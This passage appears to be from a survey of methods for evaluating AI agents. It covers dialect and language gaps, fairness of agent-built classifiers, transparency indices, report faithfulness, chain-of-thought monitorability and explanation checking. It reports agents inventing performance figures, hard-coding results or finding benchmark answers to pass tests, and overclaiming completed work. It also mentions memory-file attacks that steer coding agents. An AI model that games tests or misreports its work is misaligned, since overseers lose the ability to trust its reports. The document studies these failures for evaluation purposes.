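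The changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05, uncorrected for multiple tests. Because the task stays the same, any consistent loss must come from the wording. But Chen and colleagues didn't test AAVE, and they used every documented feature of each variety as densely as possible, which they describe as a deliberate worst case. Their results show that a 2026 agent can still be sensitive to dialect, but not how large the gap would be for people who speak these varieties.

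Indirect and formal requests mainly caused the agent to leave things undone. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls it made fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, while its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which it called no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2% when the request was formal. A safety test that checks only for harmful actions would miss these omissions. If some groups of users tend to write more formally or less directly than others, the agent could complete less of their work.

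Chen and colleagues also conclude that a stronger model isn't necessarily fairer, because GPT-5.6-terra scored highest on the original wording but had significant losses in the most conditions. But counting significant results is a crude way to compare models. When requests on ToolTalk were indirect, GPT-5.6-terra's score fell by 22.4 points from 52.7, a loss of 42% of its successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost fewer points, 19.7, but this was 53% of its successes. Which model is more even-handed depends on whether the evaluator compares points or proportions.

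An agent that serves customers by phone also has to cope with accents. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks with computer-generated callers. Of the three factors it varied (noise, accents and turn-taking), accents reduced success the most overall. xAI's agent lost 38% of the success it had under clean conditions, while Google's was almost unaffected. The callers came from only seven voice profiles, so some of the effect may be due to particular voices. But the large difference between companies suggests that developers can reduce it.

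### Why simulated customers hide the gap

Benchmarks with simulated customers usually give a language model each customer's goal and let it choose the wording. Because the same model writes every customer's messages, there are no groups to compare. Asking the model to imitate a group may not solve this. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to default to Standard American English and that their attempts at AAVE often contain grammatical errors and reinforce harmful stereotypes.

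To measure how well simulated customers stand in for real ones, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a statistic called *expected calibration error*. They grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers, and compared this rate with the agent's success with people:

calibration error = sum over difficulty levels i of wᵢ × |human successᵢ − simulated successᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. Suppose a hard level and an easy level are equally common. Simulated customers succeed 20% of the time on the hard level and 80% on the easy one, while people succeed 40% and 60% of the time. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 20 points. The errors cancel in the average because the simulation is too pessimistic about the hard tasks and too optimistic about the easy ones.

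The American participants showed a similar pattern. They succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that the simulated customer never completed, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks that it completed in 60% of runs. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 18–34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for both Indians and AAVE speakers.

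Part of the difference in calibration error between dialects reflects the gap in success rates. The simulated customers averaged a 50.0% success rate on the 18 tasks, which happens to be close to the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points above the rate for AAVE speakers. A group with a lower success rate will therefore tend to have a higher calibration error here, even if the simulation resembles its members at least as closely in other ways.

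Chance also inflates the error for every group. The researchers set each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs. A task that succeeds 15% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all five and being classed as "never succeeds", and any later success then counts as miscalibration. When they reran the simulation with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They attributed this to the instruction, but some tasks would probably have moved in a rerun without it.

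Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a larger comparison that includes the missing baseline. They had 451 people, in three separate batches, work through all 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulated customers based on different models. The calibration error between batches of people was 8.1 points. For the simulated customers in the main results, it ranged from 9.6 to 22.0, so the best ones were nearly as close to a batch of people as another batch was, at least by this measure.

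Even so, simulating customers with most general-purpose models overestimated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Differences in the conversations may explain this. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15% for people, and wrote three words or fewer in 1% of turns, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to provide more information up front and to cooperate when the agent made a mistake, so the agent rarely faced an impatient customer or an incomplete request.

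Zhou and colleagues combined four measures of behaviour with the calibration error and the customers' ratings of the agent into a 0-to-100 index of realism. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Models fine-tuned to imitate users did no better, and using a more capable general-purpose model didn't reliably raise the score.

Changing the prompt has had mixed results. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indians but increased it by 8.6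 for Kenyans. A developer who tunes one simulated customer to match people on average could make it a worse substitute for some groups.

The choice of model to play the customer also affects the success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the rate was 67.0% when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the two dialects. An evaluator who simulated each group's customers with a different model could easily mistake such a difference for unfairness.

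Evaluators therefore need many real people from each group to measure a success gap. If one group succeeds 50% of the time and another 39%, a study needs about 320 conversations per group, or 80 people doing four tasks each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A five-point gap would take about 1,560 conversations per group. Both figures treat conversations as independent, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons of agents and having people complete a smaller set of tasks as a check. Their participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language, so a check with a similar sample could still miss a gap.

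Evaluators should also ask the participants whether they got what they wanted. In the same study, people judged 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can be wrong, since they don't see the whole database. But when the two measures disagree so often, a gap between groups in the benchmark's success rate may not match the gap in how well the agent served them.

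### Agents working in other languages

It is easier to compare languages than dialects, because an evaluator can translate a whole benchmark. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, translated 805 tasks from four benchmarks into 11 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. Only the user's request changes language. The websites, code and tools stay in English, as they often do for people who use agents in other languages. For each benchmark and agent, the researchers calculate a *multilingual effect*:

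multilingual effect = score in English − average score in the other 11 languages

A higher score on the security benchmark means that more attacks succeed, so they reverse the sign of the change from English to the other languages. The table shows the change without reversing the sign, so an increase means a loss of security.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Change outside English, original models | Change with GPT-5-mini throughout |
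|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Correct answers to questions that need web research and tools | −12 points | −10 points |
| Agent Security Bench | Attacks that succeed | +14.6 points | +14.6 points |
| MATH | Correct solutions to hard mathematics problems | −0.1 points | −0.9 points |
| SWE-bench | Successful repairs to code | −1.3 points | −0.3 points |

Success on GAIA fell from 47.4% in English to an average of 35.8% in the other languages. Scores on mathematics and coding hardly changed, probably because those requests consist mostly of equations and code, which don't need translating. The GAIA agent did no worse on the mathematics problems in the other languages, which supports this explanation. A developer therefore can't use a multilingual coding score to predict how well an agent will work as a general assistant for the same users.

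Translation itself can cause failures. Native speakers checked 2,200 of the translated tasks and found 94.2% answerable. If agents always fail the other 5.8%, GAIA's 47.4% success rate would drop by about three points. Hofman and colleagues also translated the requests back into English before giving them to the agent, which raised success on GAIA to 42% and recovered about half of the loss. The agent was reading English in this test, so meaning lost in the two translations is a more natural explanation for most of the remaining loss than the one Hofman and colleagues give, which is that agents are limited in how they reason across languages.

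Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, separate these causes more thoroughly. They tested seven agents in English and ten other languages on tasks in a simulated phone environment, with three attempts per task. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. The researchers then examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures in other languages on tasks it could do in English. They attributed 55% of its gap to the agent, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading errors. For example, one task asked about events whose "titles" began with a certain word, but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. Claude failed all three attempts in each of those languages. Attributing the whole gap to Claude would therefore make its share look nearly twice as large as it is.

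The gap persists in newer models and a wider range of languages. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 23 languages, translating the tools' descriptions and most of the environment as well as the requests. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts in languages with plentiful training data, such as English and French, and 44.8% in languages with little, such as Khmer and Tamil. GPT-5.6-Terra's success rate fell from 45.3% to 36.8%. Poor translation may again explain some of the gap, because the translations' quality ratings were also lower for the languages with less data.

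Kuang and colleagues also found that agents processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in the low-resource languages as in English on the same everyday service tasks, such as food delivery and travel. The conversations had about the same number of turns. If a provider charges by the token, speakers of these languages pay more for a service that works less often, and a success rate alone would not show the higher price.

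Plentiful training data doesn't guarantee equal service either. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026) found that task completion in telephone conversations stayed within 3.2 points of English in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, but was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The multilingual effect averages over all the languages, which would hide the Korean result, so a benchmark should also report each language's score.

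### Asking an agent to build a fair classifier

The people affected by software an agent writes may never appear in the agent's trajectory. To find out how the software treats them, an evaluator has to run it on data about different groups. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) did this for machine-learning programs written by two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*

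Two agents each had to build a program that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions. For each run, the agent received more than 17,000 training photographs labelled by skin tone and one of four instructions. The simplest was written as if by a dermatologist and didn't mention fairness. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third defined the goal as minimizing the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin without reducing overall performance. The fourth also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training. Each agent ran seven times with each instruction, for 56 runs in all.

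The researchers then tested the programs on 656 other photographs, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The fairness metric compares skin-tone groups:

AUC gap = AUC for the best-served group − AUC for the worst-served group

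The instructions specified a small gap but no maximum, so the constraint has no pass rate. Richter and colleagues instead read the programs to count how many measured fairness or included code meant to improve it.

| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | No program measured fairness or tried to improve it | No program tried to improve it |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | No program measured fairness or tried to improve it | Programs reweighted the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
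| Minimise the gap | 3 of 7 measured it and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reported AUC by group |
| Minimise the gap, with suggested methods | 7 of 7 measured it and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reweighted skin-tone groups |

More detailed instructions led to more attempts at fairness but didn't make the programs fairer. Even when AIDE gave extra weight to underrepresented skin tones, the AUC for the darkest group was often close to chance. Scoring the code only on whether it contained a fairness step would have given AIDE full marks under the last instruction, although the step didn't benefit patients with dark skin.

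Every program the agents wrote scored at least 10 points lower in AUC than a panel of dermatologists. The programs were also less accurate and less fair than those written by human experts. The experts' programs used both overall AUC and the gap to choose which version of the trained model to keep, while the agents' search normally optimizes only predictive performance. This may explain part of the difference, and suggests developers could build a fairness measure into the search instead of relying on the prompt.

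The study covers a single medical task, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are well behind current ones. The study's design would be easy to repeat with newer agents and in other fields, such as software that screens loan applications. An evaluator could apply the usual group fairness criteria to the software's decisions. Here too, the AUC of the worst-served group should appear next to the gap.

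The evaluator also has to run the software rather than rely on the agent's report. Because of a bug, some early runs of the agent AIDE ended without executing any of the programs it had written, but it still produced final reports with invented performance figures. The researchers had to fix AIDE so that its programs ran.

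## What a transparency score can measure

Transparency usually means documentation, but researchers also use the word for how openly testers describe their tests, how accurately an agent reports its own work, and how much its written reasoning reveals. The coding agent AIDE, for example, reported performance figures for programs it had never run, and its user wouldn't have learned this from better documentation of AIDE. Evaluators can score each kind of transparency, and one agent can get very different results on them.

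### One refund run, scored four ways

Suppose a shop's agent handles a refund request for a broken kettle. It reads the refund policy, which covers the kettle, and then the identity check times out. In its reasoning, the agent notes that the check failed and decides to go ahead because the order number matches. It refunds 80, closes an unrelated ticket from the same customer and sends an email. In its final report to the shop, the agent makes four claims: it verified the customer's identity, the policy covered the kettle, it refunded 80, and it emailed a confirmation.

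| What is open to view | Measure | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| How the testers ran the benchmark | Share of the necessary details that their paper gives | 2 of 5 |
| What the agent is and how its developer tested it | Share of listed items that the developer has published | 8 of 8 |
| What the agent did, according to its report | Share of its claims that the trajectory supports | 3 of 4 |
| | Share of its consequential actions that the report mentions | 2 of 3 |
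| What the agent's reasoning reveals | How well an observer can predict the behaviour from it | The observer spots the skipped check |

The developer's documentation is complete and the reasoning is candid. But a manager who reads only the final report will believe that the agent checked the customer's identity, and won't learn about the other ticket.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two published SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. The testers had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon's reading Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite. They went on to audit twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on static tests, where a model answers each question once. Each paper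 got 1, 0.5 or 0 on five fields, for full, partial or no disclosure:

disclosure score = sum of the field scores ÷ number of fields that apply

| Field | What full disclosure includes | Agent mean | Static mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, choice of tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | Scaffold version, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
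| Model settings | How the model chose its words and how many attempts it had | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Of the eight agent papers, AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, both at 0.20. None identified its software environment by a digest, a code computed from the environment's contents. Several gave only a tag, a label that someone can later attach to a different version, so anyone who repeats the test a year later may unknowingly run different software.

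The agent papers scored above their average on the scaffold field, which static tests don't have, and without it their mean would fall to about 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, that this field lowers the agent mean. The gap between the agent and static means comes from cost, benchmark identity and failures. Uneven marking explains part of the cost difference. MBPP, a static coding test, got full marks for reporting training compute and emissions, while SWE-bench got zero even though it reports training compute too. Giving MBPP a zero as well would lower the static mean to 0.59.

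A single auditor scored every paper in one pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Three half-point changes would move the agent mean by less than 0.04, so the gap would probably remain. Twelve famous papers are too few to describe the whole field. The score also measures disclosure rather than quality, so a paper could get full marks for a badly designed test. All the zeros were for omissions, not false statements, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that scaffolds automatically save the kinds of details that were omitted at the end of each run.

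### What readers can learn from published logs

None of the five fields covers whether the testers published their trajectories, although these contain far more information than a summary. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents based on nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and the team published all the logs.

They also searched part of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to check trajectories against written criteria. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which agents had located the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Readers can't tell these shortcuts from real solutions by looking at a success rate.

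Some failures in the logs were also much worse than others. Agents booking flights sometimes used the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some low scores may partly reflect the test environment.

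A scaffold from τ-bench's official code included examples from the benchmark itself, which gave agents that used it an unfair advantage. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs. The problem invalidated some of their results, and they excluded the scaffold.

A sample of Docent's findings was checked by hand, which shows how many of the flagged cases are real but not how many cases the tool missed. Because the logs are public, other researchers can look for missed cases or ask new questions without paying to repeat the runs.

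### What developers disclose about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields for each. An entry of "none found" means that the researchers found no information, while "none" means that they confirmed the feature doesn't exist. A developer that openly states that its agent has no emergency stop therefore counts as having disclosed that fact. The index doesn't combine the fields into a score, but a reader can calculate a share:

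developer disclosure = fields with information ÷ fields that apply

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 17% of all fields, but the share rose to 56% (135 of 240) for fields on safety and evaluation. That share was highest for agents that automate business processes, at 66%, and lowest for chat agents, at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in just one.

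Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card (a developer's report on tests and risks): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model leaves out the scaffold and tools, which can change how safely the agent behaves. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

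The researchers read documentation and didn't test the agents, so they couldn't tell whether a documented safeguard works. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some fields may therefore be blank because nobody found the relevant documents.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It has 100 indicators: 34 on how the company built the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. A company satisfies one indicator by disclosing how much computing the final training run took, and another by publishing its default system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Each indicator has written notes on what would satisfy it, and a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. IBM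 scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was about 41.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that the indicators changed between editions. The list of companies also changed, and the researchers had to compile the information themselves for six of the 13 because those companies hadn't submitted reports. Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

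The total score is also a poor guide to an agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents run only on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's disclosures don't describe the prompts and tools that HubSpot adds. Much of the variation in scores between companies comes from what they disclose about training. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses get about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from the few indicators relevant to its use, such as those on the system prompt and outside safety tests.

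### Whether an agent's report matches what it did

Users often read only the final report. An evaluator can compare it with the trajectory in two ways:

supported share = claims that the trajectory supports ÷ claims that the trajectory can confirm or refute

disclosed share = consequential actions that the report mentions ÷ consequential actions in the trajectory

False claims lower the supported share, and omissions lower the disclosed share. If the refund agent had written only "I refunded 80", its supported share would be 100%, but it would have disclosed just one of its three consequential actions. Evaluators need to decide in advance what counts as consequential, such as spending money, deleting data or contacting someone. Otherwise an agent could raise its disclosed share by listing every file it opened.

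**Supported claims.** Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They marked a claim as unsupported if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records justified. They left claims unresolved when the records couldn't settle them. (Yang and colleagues call unsupported claims "unfaithful", a word that other researchers use for explanations that misstate what produced a behaviour.)

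Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unsupported claim. Judging by the accuracy figures for Yang and colleagues' automatic detector, 484 of the 2,356 claims they used to test it were unsupported, so 79% were supported. The share of supported claims is fairer for comparing agents than the share of reports with an unsupported claim, because an agent that writes longer reports has more chances to include one.

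Unsupported claims often accompany real work. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the changes never reached the pull request the user had asked it to update. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Users may be especially likely to notice overstatements, but *AgentSWE* (2026) found the same pattern without relying on user complaints. All nine unsupported reports in its comparison were claims that the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

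Automatic checking works fairly well. The detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common errors, found 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so it flagged 463 claims when 484 were unsupported. But if only 2% of an agent's claims were unsupported, false alarms would outnumber misses, and the same error rates would produce an estimate of 3.9%. Evaluators should therefore check some of the labels by hand before comparing agents that rarely make false claims.

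Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured both false claims and omissions. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as looking for security problems in a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. An agent got credit for reading a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in its tool results. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs.

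A language model then sorted the reports from these incomplete runs. The table shows four of the models and the overall result.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
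| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 ranks first of the 12 models if an evaluator counts only false claims, but Claude Opus 5 ranks first if omissions count too, because it disclosed the gap most often. A benchmark that reports only the share of claims that are supported would miss most of what Grok-4.6 left out.

An agent can report its work accurately even when the work is poor. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77% of them, though their users at least knew about the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

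These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false reports. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested agents on small code repositories and found that, in 12 runs, most of 14 agent configurations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut. That study also uses counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare each agent's final message with its command log and find destructive commands the agent never mentioned. This takes less computation than having a language model judge every report, but it can miss an unusually worded disclosure.

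*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) comes closer to measuring the disclosed share. It tested whether agents that went ahead with an action told the user about a complication, such as a second record matching the request. In one set of tests with reversible actions, 11 of 12 agents told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. In similar tests where the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation went through. For irreversible actions, evaluators should therefore record when the agent disclosed the complication as well as whether it did.

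### Predicting behaviour from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can use this reasoning to detect or predict what the model does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process. For example, the reasoning could omit much of that process and still reveal that the model skipped an identity check.

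In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability evaluations that other researchers now use. As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes them, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and some information about the task, but not the final answer. There are three types of evaluation:

- In an *intervention* evaluation, the testers add an outside influence, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether the reasoning reveals its effect.
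- In a *process* evaluation, the monitor identifies steps needed to solve the task, such as the theorems used in a proof.
- In an *outcome-property* evaluation, the monitor predicts some property of the final response.

A monitor that raised an alarm every time would catch every case, so the score has to penalise false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the usual formula:

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

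Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and specificity is how often it leaves alone cases that don't. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 100 runs and performs it in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores about 0.25. Some researchers report the square root instead, which here would be 0.85, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

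Intervention evaluations are harder to score because when a hint doesn't change the model's behaviour, the reasoning has no effect to reveal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) collected 30 responses to each problem with the intervention and 30 without it. It kept only problems where the intervention clearly changed the behaviour, then scored the monitor on separate responses. Using the same responses for both steps would have favoured problems where chance had exaggerated the effect.

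Even then, nobody can be sure which individual responses the intervention changed. Suppose a model gives an answer in 40% of runs without a hint and 70% with it. The hint must have caused the answer in at least 30 of every 100 runs, but the other 40 runs that gave it might have done so without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this point about intervention scores in general, since they use observed outcomes to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

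A monitorability score also depends on the monitor, since a more capable one may extract more from the same reasoning. Evaluators should therefore use the same monitor for every agent they compare. They also need to decide whether the monitor has access to the tool calls. If the tool calls show that the agent never completed the identity check, the monitor doesn't need the reasoning, so a high score would show that the agent is easy to supervise but not that its reasoning is informative.

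Outsiders can't measure the monitorability of many commercial agents because they can't see the agents' full reasoning. Staufer and colleagues found that only ten of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while six showed summaries.

When an agent's reasoning is available, it may contain information that the final report leaves out. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) examined what coding agents reveal about memory files, which store information for later sessions. An attacker can use these files to steer an agent towards insecure code. Agents using Qwen and DeepSeek models rarely named the memory file in their final message, but named it far more often in their reasoning and sometimes called it an attack. Claude Code named it in both places in about two thirds of sessions. Agents produced insecure code whether or not they had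 flagged the file, so a developer who reads the warning still has to check the code.

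## Scoring explanations of what an agent did

An evaluator can check an agent's report of its actions against the log. The agent's reasons are harder to check, because the log records what happened but not what caused it. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the behaviour. Some common tests of explanations measure only plausibility or consistency with the log.

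### A true account of the steps with a false reason

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for money back on a broken kettle. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy and asks for a photo of the damage. The customer sends a blurred photo, and the agent refuses the refund. It explains that it checked the order and the policy, asked for a photo, and refused because the photo didn't show the damage.

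The agent describes every step correctly. But the customer's account also has a note about earlier returns, and under the policy, the agent must ignore it. Suppose this note is what usually makes the agent refuse. Then the explanation gives a false reason for the refusal, and a customer who believes it will waste time taking a better photo.

### Why feature attribution doesn't explain a run

Developers of ordinary classifiers often explain a prediction by *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of the input moved the output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied two standard attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to programs that sort job advertisements into IT and other work. The word "software" pushed predictions towards IT, and "accounting" pushed them away. After slight changes to the inputs, the ranking of features stayed more similar for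 a simple model (an average rank correlation of 0.86) than for a neural network (0.61). A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a method may make the same mistake every time.

An agent's run is a sequence of outputs, and each action changes what the agent reads next. Attribution might show that the blurred photo influenced the final refusal, but not why the agent asked for a photo. As Chaduvula and colleagues point out, an evaluator who attributes each step separately would also need to know which other actions the agent could have taken, what information it had at that step, and how to combine the separate scores into one account.

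Chaduvula and colleagues instead had GPT-5 read whole trajectories and mark violations of six rubrics, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. The table shows the results for 50 τ-bench airline tasks, with o4-mini as the agent.

| Rubric | What it requires | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Actions that fit the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
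| Plan adherence | A coherent plan throughout | 21% | 13% |
| Tool correctness | Valid tool calls | 32% | 45% |
| Tool choice | The right tool for each sub-task | 26% | 29% |
| State consistency | Keeping track of the facts so far | 53% | 19% |
| Error recovery | Noticing errors and recovering | 68% | 68% |

Losing track of the facts was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. Only 16 runs had the violation, ten failed and six successful. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, before correcting for the six rubrics tested. The percentages imply 31 successes in total, but the paper reports 28.

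On AssistantBench, the agent succeeded in only two of 33 tasks. Chaduvula and colleagues call choosing the wrong tool decisive there, because it occurred in 48% of failures and in neither success. But if tool choice had nothing to do with success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run included a wrong choice.

Rubrics can direct a developer to a particular fault in a particular run, which attribution can't do reliably, but they don't establish the fault's cause. Chaduvula and colleagues also trained a small model to predict success from the six rubrics and applied SHAP to it. Intent alignment was the most influential rubric, but this explains the small model's predictions, not why any one run failed. The agent in the kettle example could also pass all six rubrics while giving a false reason.

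### Checking an explanation against the log

An evaluator can check an explanation against the recorded trace as they would an agent's final report, by looking for unsupported claims and omitted steps. The kettle explanation passes this test even though the reason it gives is false. The log contains the order, the policy, the request for a photo and the blurred image, but it does not show which of these facts produced the refusal.

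*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to write explanations as well as score them. Its program splits the user's goal into requirements, such as confirming who the customer is. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent treated a requirement as settled and what evidence the agent had, from its own notes or from a tool. Ordinary code discards any proposal that doesn't point to a real log entry and compares what the agent did with the evidence. If the agent pays a refund after the identity check times out, the program labels the step "ungrounded", because the agent treated the customer's identity as settled without evidence. Finally, a language model turns this step-by-step record into prose.

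Vineis and colleagues ran the program on 548 logs of agents answering questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. For 32 of the logs, a person made the same kind of record by hand, and the researchers calculated:

record score = requirements recorded correctly, summed over steps ÷ requirements in the human record, summed over steps

The program averaged 0.816, while a single prompt that asked the same language model to fill in the whole record averaged 0.061. One wrong label or piece of evidence made a requirement count as wrong, and 74% of the single-prompt records scored zero, so 0.061 is a poor guide to how much the single prompt got right. The program scored lowest, at 0.644, on eight logs from an outside dataset that mostly recorded the agent's reasoning and contained no explicit calls to external tools.

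People also rated the prose explanations. When a model explained a log from a single prompt, raters judged 73% of its explanations reasonably complete but gave 46% the lowest mark for accuracy against the log. They gave 31% of these explanations a positive overall rating, compared with 97% of those from the full program. Vineis and colleagues call accuracy against the log "faithfulness", but an explanation can match the log and still give the wrong reason for what the agent did.

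Matching the correct answer doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model whose reasoning names one of five types of intervention. Training raised agreement between the named type and the correct one from 38% to as much as 47%. According to the paper, this should not be treated as a gain in faithfulness, because a model can name the right reason without having acted on it.

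### Having a reader predict what the agent will do

An explanation that gives the real reason for a decision should help a reader predict what the agent will do in similar cases. To test an explanation, an evaluator records it with the decision, then prepares similar cases. A reader, either a person or another model, predicts the agent's decision in each case, first without the explanation and then with it. The agent then handles the same cases, and the evaluator counts the correct predictions made with and without the explanation. In a longer run, the evaluator can change a chosen step and have the reader predict the agent's next action.

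Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the result as a share of the possible improvement:

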